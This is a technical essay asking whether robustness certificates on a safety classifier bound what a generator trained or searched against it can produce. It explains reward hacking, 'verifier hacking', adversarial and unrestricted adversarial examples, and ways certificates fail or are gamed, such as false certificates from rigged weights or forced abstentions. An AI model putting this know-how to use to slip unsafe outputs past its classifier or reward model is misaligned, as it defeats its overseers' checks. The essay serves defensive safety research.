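# Whether local robustness certificates can constrain a policy trained against a safety classifier

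## Safety classifiers, robustness certificates and policies trained against them

A safety classifier is a learned model that accepts or rejects the outputs of another system. Developers use it in place of a written definition of what is safe. They attach such classifiers to image generators and chatbots to block bad outputs and to supply a training signal. Here, "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, means any system, including an image generator, that developers train to produce outputs the classifier scores well.

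A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's verdict is the same for every input within a stated distance of one input. Computer scientists developed certificates to stop attackers from flipping a verdict with a tiny change to an ordinary photograph. A developer needs a further argument to show that a policy trained against the classifier cannot end up producing unsafe outputs with a passing score, because each certificate covers only the neighbourhood of a particular input and the policy may produce outputs anywhere.

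### Why a learned model stands in for the definition

A computer can check exactly whether a sum is correct or a chess move is legal, but nobody has an exact test for whether a picture is "not violent". No formula over pixel values separates a boxing match from an assault, and a person still has to apply a written rule to each picture. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that human values such as wellbeing and good judgment are hard to define and measure, while easily measured things such as clicks and watch time often leave out what people care about. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts image generation with tasks whose answers a program can verify, and describes the available image scorers as imperfect proxies for human preference.

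Developers therefore collect examples, ask people to label them, and train a neural network to predict the labels. The network classifies any input, even one unlike all the examples, usually by comparing a numerical score with a threshold. An output's true label is the one that the people who set the specification would give it after full consideration, and the classifier only estimates this label. A false acceptance occurs when the classifier accepts an output whose true label is unsafe.

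Learned scorers can be poor estimators even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of generated images in which human judges had marked one image as free of visual defects and the other as defective. A scorer built to predict human preference rated the clean image higher in 108 pairs, about what chance would produce. That scorer measures appeal, not safety, so the figure does not transfer to a violence classifier, but it shows that a model can perform its nominal task and still miss something any viewer would notice.

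### Three ways of optimizing against a classifier

The most direct use of a classifier is as a training reward. The policy produces a batch of outputs, the classifier scores each one, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. After thousands of rounds, the policy may behave quite differently from the starting model. A learned scorer used this way is called a reward model. Training can continue past the point where a higher score still means a better output, which is called over-optimization. Hong and colleagues found distorted objects and duplicated limbs in high-scoring images under every reward they tried. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where policies exploit accidental correlations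 in the reward model so that the score rises while the behaviour gets worse. A common precaution is to penalize the policy for its KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence, given here in nats, measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from a reference distribution, in this case the starting model's.

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and use the classifier as a filter, generating many candidates and keeping the one with the best score, a technique known as best-of-N. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it to diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. They generated images from many noise patterns and used a scoring model, which they call a verifier, to choose the best. With more candidates, the selected images became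 less varied and drifted toward the scorer's biases, an effect they named "verifier hacking". Unlike retraining, filtering can only return something that the unmodified generator would already produce, however rarely.

Unlike best-of-N sampling, direct search uses each of the verifier's scores to guide the next attempt. In one version that Ma and colleagues describe, the search starts from one noise pattern, tries several neighbours at a fixed distance from it, generates an image from each, moves to the pattern with the best score, and repeats. If the verifier is differentiable, the search can instead change the noise in the direction that raises the score fastest. Ma and colleagues introduced small steps to reduce verifier hacking, so a short search may well exploit the verifier less than unrestricted best-of-N sampling does. A long search can still move far from its starting point, because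 only the size of each step is limited. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) lists among its limitations that the images such a search finds might serve as adversarial examples against the verifier.

A developer needs to bound the reachable output set, which contains every output that the policy could produce after any training or search it may undergo. This set is larger than the set of outputs observed so far.

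### Adversarial examples and the certificates that answer them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. The topic began to attract wide attention in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that an image classifier could label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy that looked identical to a human viewer. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an illustration in which faint noise changes the label on a picture from panda to gibbon.

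Testing a defence against known attacks gives no assurance that it will withstand new ones. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes one such sequence. Researchers trained classifiers on examples of single-step attacks, and attackers switched to attacks with several steps. Researchers responded with defensive distillation, which newer attacks then defeated. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports that three papers had by then shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than their inventors reported.

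Certificates were the way out of this cycle. A classifier that gives the verdict *F*(*x*) on input *x* is locally robust at *x* with radius *r* if *F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every *x*′ within distance *r* of *x*. A certificate is a proof of this property. Some methods obtain the proof by tracking bounds through the network's layers, and others by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input. The proof covers every *x*′ up to a distance called the certified radius, so within that radius it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

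The definition does not include the true label, so a wrong verdict can also have a certificate, as Cullen and colleagues stress. Somebody has to supply the correct label separately. An anchor is a reference input that has both a known correct label and a certificate. Researchers usually summarize a classifier by its verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at a given radius.

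All of this requires a way to measure the distance between inputs. For images the choice is easy, because an image is a list of numbers. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each position. Other distances in the same family, called ℓp, use only the largest single difference or add up the absolute differences. None of these distances closely matches human perception. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which a viewer barely notices but which produces a large numerical distance for most images.

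Text has no comparable scale, since nothing lies halfway between one word and another. The usual substitute is to count either the positions at which two texts differ or the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. This works well for some attacks, such as those that reverse a sentiment classifier's output by swapping a few words for synonyms. But the count is only loosely related to meaning, since adding a single "not" can reverse the true label and a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word.

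### A running example

Suppose a developer trains a generator of 32-by-32-pixel colour images against a classifier for "not violent". Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The developer has 10,000 labelled images and a certificate of Euclidean radius 0.5 at each one. This assumption is generous, because real classifiers are not certified at many of their test images.

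A certificate with a radius of 0.5 protects an image only against changes that a viewer would struggle to see, or against a more visible change confined to very few values. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, a distance of √3 (about 1.73), which is outside the radius. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over all 3,072 values alters each by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For comparison, the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is √3072, about 55.4.

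### An attacker with a starting point, and a policy without one

The argument against relying on certificates here is that they were designed for an attacker who slightly changes an honest input whose correct label is not in doubt. Because the change is slight, the altered input keeps its true label, so a proof that the classifier's verdict stays the same is also a proof that it remains correct. A policy doesn't start from an honest input. It generates its output from scratch, or from random noise and a prompt, and its training favours whatever scores well. Nobody has established the true label of anything near that output, and there may be no certified input close enough to guarantee the classifier's verdict. The 10,000 certificates in the example can all be valid while the generator learns to produce a violent image that the classifier accepts.

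Selecting outputs by score makes the problem worse, because optimization favours high scores and a false acceptance has a passing score by definition. The classifier's ordinary error rate is therefore a less reliable guide to how many outputs outside the certified regions are false acceptances than it might be if outputs fell there at random. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained policies whose gibberish outscored good reference answers on a top-ranked reward model, although random text scored poorly on it.

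Gilmer and colleagues made the point about starting points while writing about human attackers and computer security. They classify attackers by what inputs they may submit. Some attackers are given an item drawn from ordinary data and must keep their changes undetectable, or at least preserve the content. Others may build an input from scratch if it looks unsuspicious or carries some payload, and the least restricted may submit anything. Most published defences assumed the most restricted case, an undetectable change to a given item, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real system where an attacker would face that restriction. Spammers, for example, design image attachments from scratch to evade filters. A generator in training is more like these spammers than like an attacker who alters a given item, because it may submit anything if the classifier's score is its only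 reward.

Gilmer and colleagues also explain that a small certified region lets researchers apply a known label to nearby points, and so evaluate a model on inputs that nobody labelled, but those points make up a small fraction of the input space. One of their experiments shows that robustness in such a region may imply little about inputs outside it. They took a classifier of handwritten digits that had withstood many attacks that made small changes, and altered the background freely while leaving the digits alone. Its accuracy under this attack was zero. The classifier had been trained for robustness, not certified, but a certificate for the same small changes would not have covered the altered images either.

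Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly extend the concern from human attackers to trained systems. They argue that if one network encodes a learned measure of what is good and another must maximize it, the second has an incentive to find and exploit the first one's errors, much as adversarial examples do. They still recommend research on better certificates, but warn against concentrating on small perturbations.

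*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR AI, distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems, which developers use to train or check it. A safety classifier is a helper. The risk that the main system exploits a helper depends on its ability and incentive to do so. The incentive is strongest when the helper supplies the training signal, because training then rewards a higher score directly. FAR AI rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and low to medium for tools that only audit a finished system. Even an auditing tool comes under some optimization pressure if developers abandon or adjust training runs based on its results. This exploitation does not require scheming, because an ordinary learning algorithm can produce it.

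These ratings are subjective, by the essay's own account, and its most striking evidence comes from the board game Go. An adversary beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games despite being trained with less than 14% as much compute. Although the result concerns a Go program rather than a safety classifier, it shows that high average skill can coexist with weaknesses that an optimizer can find using much less compute.

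Mangal and colleagues defend certification by arguing that local robustness is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters, and that only proof ends the contest between attack and defence within the stated distance. They add that nobody can define similarity of meaning formally enough to certify it, so wider guarantees have to build on numerical distances.

One can accept both sentences and still doubt that the certificates constrain the generator. That doubt would go away if the 10,000 anchors formed a cover, meaning that every reachable output lay within the certified radius of at least one anchor, and if true labels did not change inside those radii. Otherwise, a developer might look for a property that holds over the whole input space, such as a small Lipschitz constant, which is the most a function's value can change per unit of distance in its input. A small constant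 prevents the classifier's score from changing abruptly anywhere, but over a long enough distance the score can still rise from rejection to acceptance while the picture stays violent.

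## Reading what a certificate proves

Two safety classifiers can both have a certified radius of 0.5 and still offer very different assurances. To compare them, a reader needs to know which function and input the proof covers, how distance is measured, and how likely the procedure is to issue a false certificate. Even then, the certificate shows only that the verdict is constant within the radius, not whether it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that no current certification method comes close to establishing correctness, so a reader must add a separate assumption about the true label.

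### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing requires the least of the classifier, because it works with any network and uses only the network's outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the guarantee in the form given below in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

A developer starts with an ordinary classifier *f*, the base classifier, and uses it to define a second one, *g*, the smoothed classifier. The verdict *g*(*x*) is whichever verdict *f* is most likely to give after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has changed every value in *x*. Let *p* be the probability of that most likely verdict. For a classifier with two verdicts, Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* gives the same verdict at every point closer to *x* than

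*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where distance is Euclidean and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. About 84% of a normal distribution lies below the point one standard deviation above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.84 therefore gives a radius of about 0.5, and a share of 0.99 gives 1.16.

The proof compares the clouds of noisy copies around *x* before and after someone moves it by a distance *d*. The two clouds still overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that the base classifier that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its winning share drops from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*). With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.84, a move of 0.3 leaves the winning verdict with at least 65% of the votes, and a move of 0.5 may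 leave it with only half. This limit on *d* is the best possible for a given *p*, because for any longer move there is some base classifier with the same *p* for which the verdict of *g* would change.

The certified radius is much smaller than the typical distance the noise moves an image. In the running example, an image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves a copy about 27.7 away from the original. The base classifier votes on these distant, very grainy copies, but the proof covers only the verdicts of *g* within about 0.5 of *x*. A developer can enlarge the radius by raising σ, but the added noise obscures the picture. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to reduce this trade-off by using a second network to estimate a suitable noise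 level for each input.

### What sampling does to the radius

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They first run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common verdict. They then run it on 100,000 new copies, count how many receive that verdict, and calculate a lower bound on *p* that is wrong with probability at most α, which they set at 0.001. They use this bound to calculate the certified radius, and give no certificate if the bound is one half or less.

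The number of samples therefore limits the radius that can be certified. When all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on *p* is 0.001 raised to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. The inverse normal function turns that into 3.81, so with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.9. This limit applies even to a classifier that accepts every possible image, though no change to the image could alter its verdict. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses 10,000 samples, which would lower the limit for an ordinary smoothed classifier to about 1.6. Increasing the radius by adding samples quickly becomes impractical, since a radius of 2.5 at the same σ would require about 24 million copies, all in agreement.

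The error probability applies to each certificate separately, so up to ten of the 10,000 certificates in the running example could be false on average. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that even an error rate below 0.1% rules smoothing out where security is critical, and that a lower rate would take many more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated. A developer could set α at one in ten million, which keeps the chance of even one false certificate among the 10,000 below 0.1%, and the ceiling with 100,000 samples would fall only from about 1.9 to 1.8. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α. The time that sampling takes is harder to avoid. Their procedure took 15 seconds for each small image on a graphics card of the time, and at that rate 10,000 anchors would take about 42 hours.

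### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A different kind of certificate needs no sampling. Suppose a classifier accepts an image when its score *s*(*x*) is above zero, and suppose the score cannot change by more than *K* per unit of distance. To reverse the verdict, the score has to move by at least |*s*(*x*)|, and that takes a distance of at least

|*s*(*x*)| / *K*.

This quotient is a certified radius, and computing it takes only one run of the network. If the network instead produces a separate score for each verdict, the margin is the gap between the highest score and the second-highest. The radius in Euclidean distance is then the margin divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant. The √2 is needed because a single change to the image can lower the highest score and raise the second-highest at the same time.

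Smoothing is a special case. The quantity Φ⁻¹(*p*), computed from the smoothed classifier's vote share, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Dividing it by 1/σ gives σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*), the same radius as before.

A large margin does not guarantee a large radius. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same small photograph. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, but it shrank to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

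Finding a small enough *K* is difficult. A developer can always multiply the constants of the individual layers, but for an ordinary trained network the product is usually a gross overestimate, which makes the certified radius tiny. Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, and train them with a loss that rewards large margins. This restricts the choice of architecture. Attention layers, a basic component of language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built from such layers) with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A developer whose safety classifier is a standard transformer would probably have to use smoothing.

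### Tracking bounds through a network

Bound propagation starts from a trained network and a chosen radius around an image. The verifier computes a range, or a more complicated region, containing every value the first layer could produce for any image within that radius. It then does the same for each later layer, using the previous layer's region as the input. If every score in the final region leads to the same verdict, the image has a certificate.

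The regions are larger than necessary because computing them exactly would take too long, and the excess tends to build up over many layers. The verdict may therefore be constant even when the verifier fails to prove it. Exact methods can determine whether it is constant, but the problem is NP-complete for common networks, so in the worst case the known algorithms take time that grows exponentially with network size.

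In 2023, Mangal and colleagues reported that no verifier working on finished networks had achieved nontrivial results under Euclidean distance for adversarially trained models of the size used in verification competitions. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports nontrivial Euclidean certificates on every network it tested, including adversarially trained ones, though these networks are still small by current standards. Its verified accuracies were 2 to 11.5% above those of a comparable earlier verifier.

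### The certified function and the one in use

Smoothing certificates apply only to the smoothed classifier *g*. They guarantee nothing about the base classifier *f*, not even that it agrees with *g* on the unaltered anchor. A developer may be tempted to use *f*'s score as the generator's reward during training, because it takes one run of *f*, while estimating *g* takes hundreds or thousands. The generator would then be trained to satisfy a function that has no certificates.

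In practice, *g* also has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure takes a vote over noisy copies of the input and abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies and on 1% when it used 10,000. They warn that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make the vote nearly even and so force frequent abstentions. A system that treats abstentions as acceptances would lose its intended protection.

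The proof may also describe an idealized network, because certificates normally assume exact arithmetic on real numbers and computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found inputs where this difference makes a certificate false, even though the certifier had been formally verified. Murray also showed that someone who controls a network's weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. This attack is mainly a concern for a developer who gets the classifier from someone else.

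Ordinary programming errors can also produce false certificates. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the published code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although there were many adversarial examples within that distance. Brau and colleagues also warn about the power method, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant that approaches the true value from below. If the program stops too early, it underestimates the constant and reports a radius that is too large.

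### A certificate for text

*CERT-ED* (2024) adapts smoothing to text by deleting tokens (words or parts of words) where the image method adds noise. It deletes each token with a fixed probability, runs the base classifier on what is left, repeats this many times, and takes the most common verdict. Its radius is measured in edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

Suppose someone makes *r* edits to a text, and let *q* be the probability of deleting any given token. With probability *q*ʳ, the random deletions remove every token that the edits touched, leaving the same text as deletion from the original would, so the base classifier gives both the same verdict. The edits can therefore lower the winning vote share *p* by at most 1 − *q*ʳ, and the verdict holds if *p* − (1 − *q*ʳ) is still above one half. With *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.99, it holds for up to six edits, but the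 base classifier must judge the text from about a tenth of its tokens. At *q* = 0.5, the same vote share would not certify the verdict against even one edit.

*AdaptDel* (2025) lets the deletion rate vary from one input to another. It also compares its method with RanMASK, which hides a fixed fraction of the words. RanMASK's certificate counts only the positions at which two texts differ, so it covers replacements but not insertions or deletions. Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz certificate for text, which gives a radius in edits from a single run of the network.

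*AdaptDel* also reports the number of texts inside a certified region, which can be huge even when the region covers a tiny fraction of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token text has about 10³⁷ variants that differ in exactly six positions, out of about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of that length.

A text certificate can guarantee a mistake. Suppose a safety classifier correctly accepts the sentence "Do not mix bleach with ammonia" and is certified to give the same output after any one-word edit. Deleting "not" is such an edit, so the certificate proves that the classifier also accepts the opposite advice. Someone would therefore have to check that the permitted edits preserve the meaning.

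What a certificate proves depends on the classifier's verdict at the anchor as well as on the radius. *RS-Del* (2023), which introduced the deletion method for sequences of any kind, notes in a study of malware detection that robustness matters less for harmless files, because attackers have little reason to get them misclassified. It therefore lets developers trade errors and robustness between the two classes. For the image generator, a certificate at a violent anchor guarantees that similar pictures are rejected, and one at a harmless anchor guarantees that similar pictures are accepted. Training for a high score pushes the generator away from regions certified as rejected, but nothing makes it end up in regions certified as accepted.

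### How much current classifiers can certify

The two usual test sets for images are CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand categories. Hu and colleagues report some of the best recent results for Lipschitz certificates. The last column of the table converts each radius into the most someone could brighten every value in the image without leaving the certified region, measured in the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image file. The ImageNet entries assume a common image size of 224 by 224 pixels.

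| Test set | Certified radius | Verified robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Uniform brightening allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% | 92.7% | 0.65 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 68.6% | 92.7% | 1.3 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% | 92.7% | 1.9 steps |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 41.2% | 57.0% | 0.09 steps |
| ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% | 0.66 steps |

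The three CIFAR-10 rows are for one network, which Hu and colleagues trained with additional synthetic images. The ImageNet rows are for two separate networks, one for each radius, so a developer could not get both results from the same network.

If the classifier in the running example performed like the CIFAR-10 network, it would have both a correct verdict and a certificate of radius 0.5 on at most 5,580 of the 10,000 labelled images. Those certificates would cover uniform brightening of a little over two steps, compared with 0.65 of a step at the more common radius of 36/255.

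Smoothing can do better at larger radii. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of a sample of 500 ImageNet images at radius 1, compared with Hu and colleagues' 22.4%, though each certificate has a small probability of error. More training data can bring further gains, but large ones would take many doublings. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training data added about 5% to certified accuracy.

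### From a constant verdict to a correct one

Mangal and colleagues distinguish three uses of the word "certification". In certified training, the developer builds the certifier into the training objective, so that the network learns to be easy to certify as well as accurate. After training, a developer can run the certifier on labelled data the network has not seen and report the verified robust accuracy. When the system is in use, it can run the certifier on every new input and refuse to answer or call in a person when the check fails. Their Theorem 5.3 covers certification after training, and Theorem 5.4 covers it in use.

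Theorem 5.3 assumes that honest inputs are drawn from some distribution and that an adversary can move each one by at most a distance ε. It also assumes that honest inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, and that moving an honest input by at most ε never changes its true label. Under these conditions, the classifier's accuracy on the altered inputs is at least as high as its verified robust accuracy on the honest ones, however the adversary moves them.

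The proof compares each altered input with its original. Both have the same true label, so the same verdict is correct for both. If the classifier was right about the original and had a certificate there, it gives the altered input the same verdict and is right again. The share of originals that meet both conditions is the verified robust accuracy. A developer can only measure this share on a finite sample, but a large sample keeps the error small. With 10,000 images drawn independently from the honest distribution, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, puts the true share no more than about 1.9 percentage points below the measured one, with 99.9% confidence.

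Suppose a system answers only when the new input itself has a certificate of radius ε. By Theorem 5.4, any input it answers is not an adversarial example. An adversary who can move an input by at most ε must have started from an original within ε of the result. The certificate covers that original, so the classifier gives the same verdict on both. That verdict may still be wrong, because the classifier may have been wrong about the original.

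The assumption about true labels may not always hold for violence. Mangal and colleagues note that differently labelled images are well separated in standard datasets, but those datasets mostly contain distinct kinds of object, such as cats and trucks. Violence comes in degrees, and two successive frames of a film might fall on opposite sides of the developer's line. A change of 0.5 surely makes no difference to the true label of most pictures. The exceptions would be borderline pictures, which a generator trained to satisfy the classifier could well produce.

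### Outputs that have no original

Both theorems require an honest original within ε of the input, and a picture generated from scratch may not have one. Suppose the generator in the running example produces a picture of a stabbing, and the classifier accepts it with a certificate of radius 0.5. The certificate shows that the classifier would also accept every picture within 0.5 of this one. By Theorem 5.4, if the picture is a slightly altered version of an honest image, the alteration did not affect the verdict. But the picture is not an altered version of anything, so the developer cannot use the theorem to judge whether the verdict is right. The picture is still "not an adversarial example", but only in the sense that nobody made it by altering another one.

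Theorem 5.3 also assumes that the adversary decides how to alter each honest input but not which honest inputs turn up, whereas a policy decides both. Suppose a classifier has a verified robust accuracy of 68.6% at some radius, and a policy keeps every output within that radius of an honest image. The classifier could still be right about fewer than 68.6% of these outputs, because the policy could place them all near the remaining 31.4% of images, where the classifier is wrong or has no certificate. The theorem would then guarantee nothing about the classifier's accuracy on them. Training for a high score could plausibly have this effect, because the 31.4% includes violent images that the classifier wrongly accepts.

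How an output was produced does not matter in itself. If a composed picture lies within the certified radius of an anchor, the classifier gives it the same verdict as the anchor, and that verdict is correct as long as the true label is also the same. This holds for each output individually, not on average over a distribution, so the policy cannot undermine it by changing which outputs it produces. But the developer has to find such an anchor for each output.

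## Measuring how far optimized outputs lie from the anchors

A developer can measure how many of a policy's outputs lie within the certified radius of an anchor. This requires the anchors, their radii, a record of the policy's outputs during training, and some human labelling. The measurement cannot bound the set of outputs the policy could reach, because it covers only outputs the policy has already produced. But it can show, with fairly little work, that a set of certificates does not apply to the policy's current outputs.

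### From saved outputs to a count of false acceptances

The developer begins by saving a random sample of outputs at regular intervals during training, with the classifier's score for each. If the classifier filters outputs or guides a search, the sample should come from the selected outputs. Sampling has to continue until training ends. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model trained to solve reasoning problems, with a reward based on an evaluator model's answers to questions about each solution. The trained model's accuracy rose, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. A developer who stopped measuring when accuracy levelled off would have missed the drop.

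The developer next computes the distance from each saved output to every anchor. An output is covered if it lies within the certified radius of at least one anchor. In the running example every radius is 0.5, so finding the nearest anchor is enough. When radii differ, a slightly farther anchor may cover an output that the nearest one does not, so the developer has to compare each distance with that anchor's own radius. Comparing one image with all 10,000 anchors takes about 31 million subtractions, which a graphics card can do quickly.

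For each checkpoint (a saved stage of training), the developer then reports the share of outputs covered and, for the others, the ratio of distance to radius. A somewhat better certificate might help if the ratio is 1.2, but probably won't if it is 20. The developer also runs the same computation on labelled photographs that are not anchors, as a baseline. If hardly any of those are covered either, low coverage of the outputs does not show that training has moved the policy.

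Coverage is hard to achieve in pixel space. A new picture that differs from its nearest anchor by 0.1 in every value is 5.5 away, eleven times the radius in the running example. A covered output is nearly a copy of a labelled image, so a generator that produces new pictures should have very few covered outputs.

Measuring these distances can also expose mistakes. The certificate guarantees rejection of every output within the certified radius of a violent anchor. If an accepted output lies within that radius, either the certificate is false or the developer scored the outputs with a function other than the certified one, such as the base classifier in randomized smoothing.

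Finally, people label a random sample of the accepted outputs that no anchor covers. If they label 300 and find none unsafe, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such outputs are false acceptances at that checkpoint. If they find six unsafe outputs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Further training can change the rate, so each checkpoint needs its own sample. A developer who mainly wants to find failures should also have people label the highest-scoring outputs, but exclude those labels from the estimate.

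A second model is a cheaper but less trustworthy labeller. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) scored policies with both the judge used in training and a separate "gold-standard" judge, which was also a language model. Policies trained against judges that did not reason step by step showed severe reward hacking. With reasoning judges, the two scores rose together. The policies may have improved, or they may have learned to produce outputs that mislead both judges. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

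### Pixels, tokens and learned features

The developer has to measure distance with the same metric as the certificate. Changing every pixel of a 28-by-28 grey image by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 if the metric is the largest single pixel difference, and 2.8 if it is Euclidean distance. The developer also has to measure images in the form that the certified function receives, because many programs rescale images before classifying them. If a program divides pixel values by 0.25, distances grow fourfold, and a radius of 0.5 on the new scale is 0.125 on the old one.

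For text, the developer counts the edits between an output and an anchor, using the certificate's tokenization and list of permitted edits. The difference in length is often enough to show that the output is outside the certified radius. For example, turning a 300-token text into a 30-token one takes at least 270 deletions, far more than the handful of edits a typical certificate allows.

Neither kind of distance matches human perception closely, so an appealing alternative is to measure distance between learned features, the numbers that a trained network computes internally for each input.

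An output can be close to an anchor in learned features and still lie outside the anchor's pixel-space certificate. A feature extractor is useful because it gives similar features to images with very different pixels, such as two photographs of the same face in different light, but the certificate covers only images with nearly the same pixels. If the extractor has Lipschitz constant *L*, two images within pixel distance *r* of each other have features at most *L* · *r* apart. A feature distance above *L* · *r* therefore proves that an output is outside radius *r*, but a smaller distance does not show whether it is inside.

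*Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the danger. The researchers altered computer-generated faces until a classifier mislabelled them, and report that the ℓp distances between the original and altered pictures were large although the two looked similar. When they plotted features extracted with VGG, an image-recognition network, the altered faces were mixed in with real ones. A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence of closeness, but a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the altered faces were well represented among ordinary ones, even though the classifier had mislabelled all of them.

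A developer could instead certify the classifier's last layers, proving that the verdict stays the same within some distance of an anchor's features. Feature distance would then be the right distance to measure. But the certified region would contain every image whose features fall near the anchor's, including any that look nothing like it, and training could lead the policy to those images. It is reasonable to assume that tiny pixel changes leave the true label the same, but there would be little support for assuming that the label stays constant throughout this region.

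### Digits that certified classifiers misread

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) ran an early, direct test of certified classifiers on images generated from scratch. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people can recognize but the classifier misclassifies, however far it is from any known image. This definition includes the usual kind of adversarial example as a special case.

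Their test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a generator that draws a requested digit from random noise, then searched for noise that made a classifier misclassify the resulting image. This is a small version of direct search against a safety classifier. They attacked two certified classifiers, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and one by Kolter and Wong. Both certificates cover changes of at most 0.1 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

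Song and colleagues produced 10,000 images for each classifier, 1,000 per digit. The images had no originals from which to take the true label, so five paid workers labeled each one, choosing a digit or "N/A" if the image was not legitimate or fitted no class. The majority choice became the label. On ordinary MNIST digits, the same procedure gave the correct label 99.6% of the time.

| Measurement | Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | Kolter and Wong |
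|---|---|---|
| Misread images in which people saw the intended digit | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| The same, for images meant as a 1 | 48.3% | 57.3% |
| The same, for images meant as an 8 | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| Certified cap on the success of small-change attacks | 35.0% | 5.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary digits | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Accuracy on confirmed images made against another classifier | 77.1% | 84.3% |

The 86.6% and 35.0% in the first row have different denominators. The first is the share of misclassified generated images in which people saw the intended digit. Song and colleagues kept only images that the classifier got wrong and restarted the search from new noise whenever it failed, so 86.6% is neither the search's success rate nor the classifier's error rate on generated digits. The 35.0% is an upper limit on the share of ordinary MNIST images whose classification an attacker could change by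 altering each pixel by at most 0.1. Song and colleagues present the two figures side by side as success rates, but the gap between them has no clear meaning.

The experiment shows that it is easy to collect many readable digits that certified classifiers misread, about 8,660 for one classifier and 8,880 for the other. The remaining images are not clear errors. People did not see a 1 in more than half of the images meant as a 1 for the first classifier, so the generator may have drawn something else.

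Song and colleagues point out that none of these images contradicts a certificate. If a readable 3 lay within 0.1 of a certified anchor showing a 3, the classifier would have to label it a 3. Song and colleagues did not report distances to the nearest anchor, but the misclassifications imply that every confirmed image lies outside the certified radius of every anchor for its own digit.

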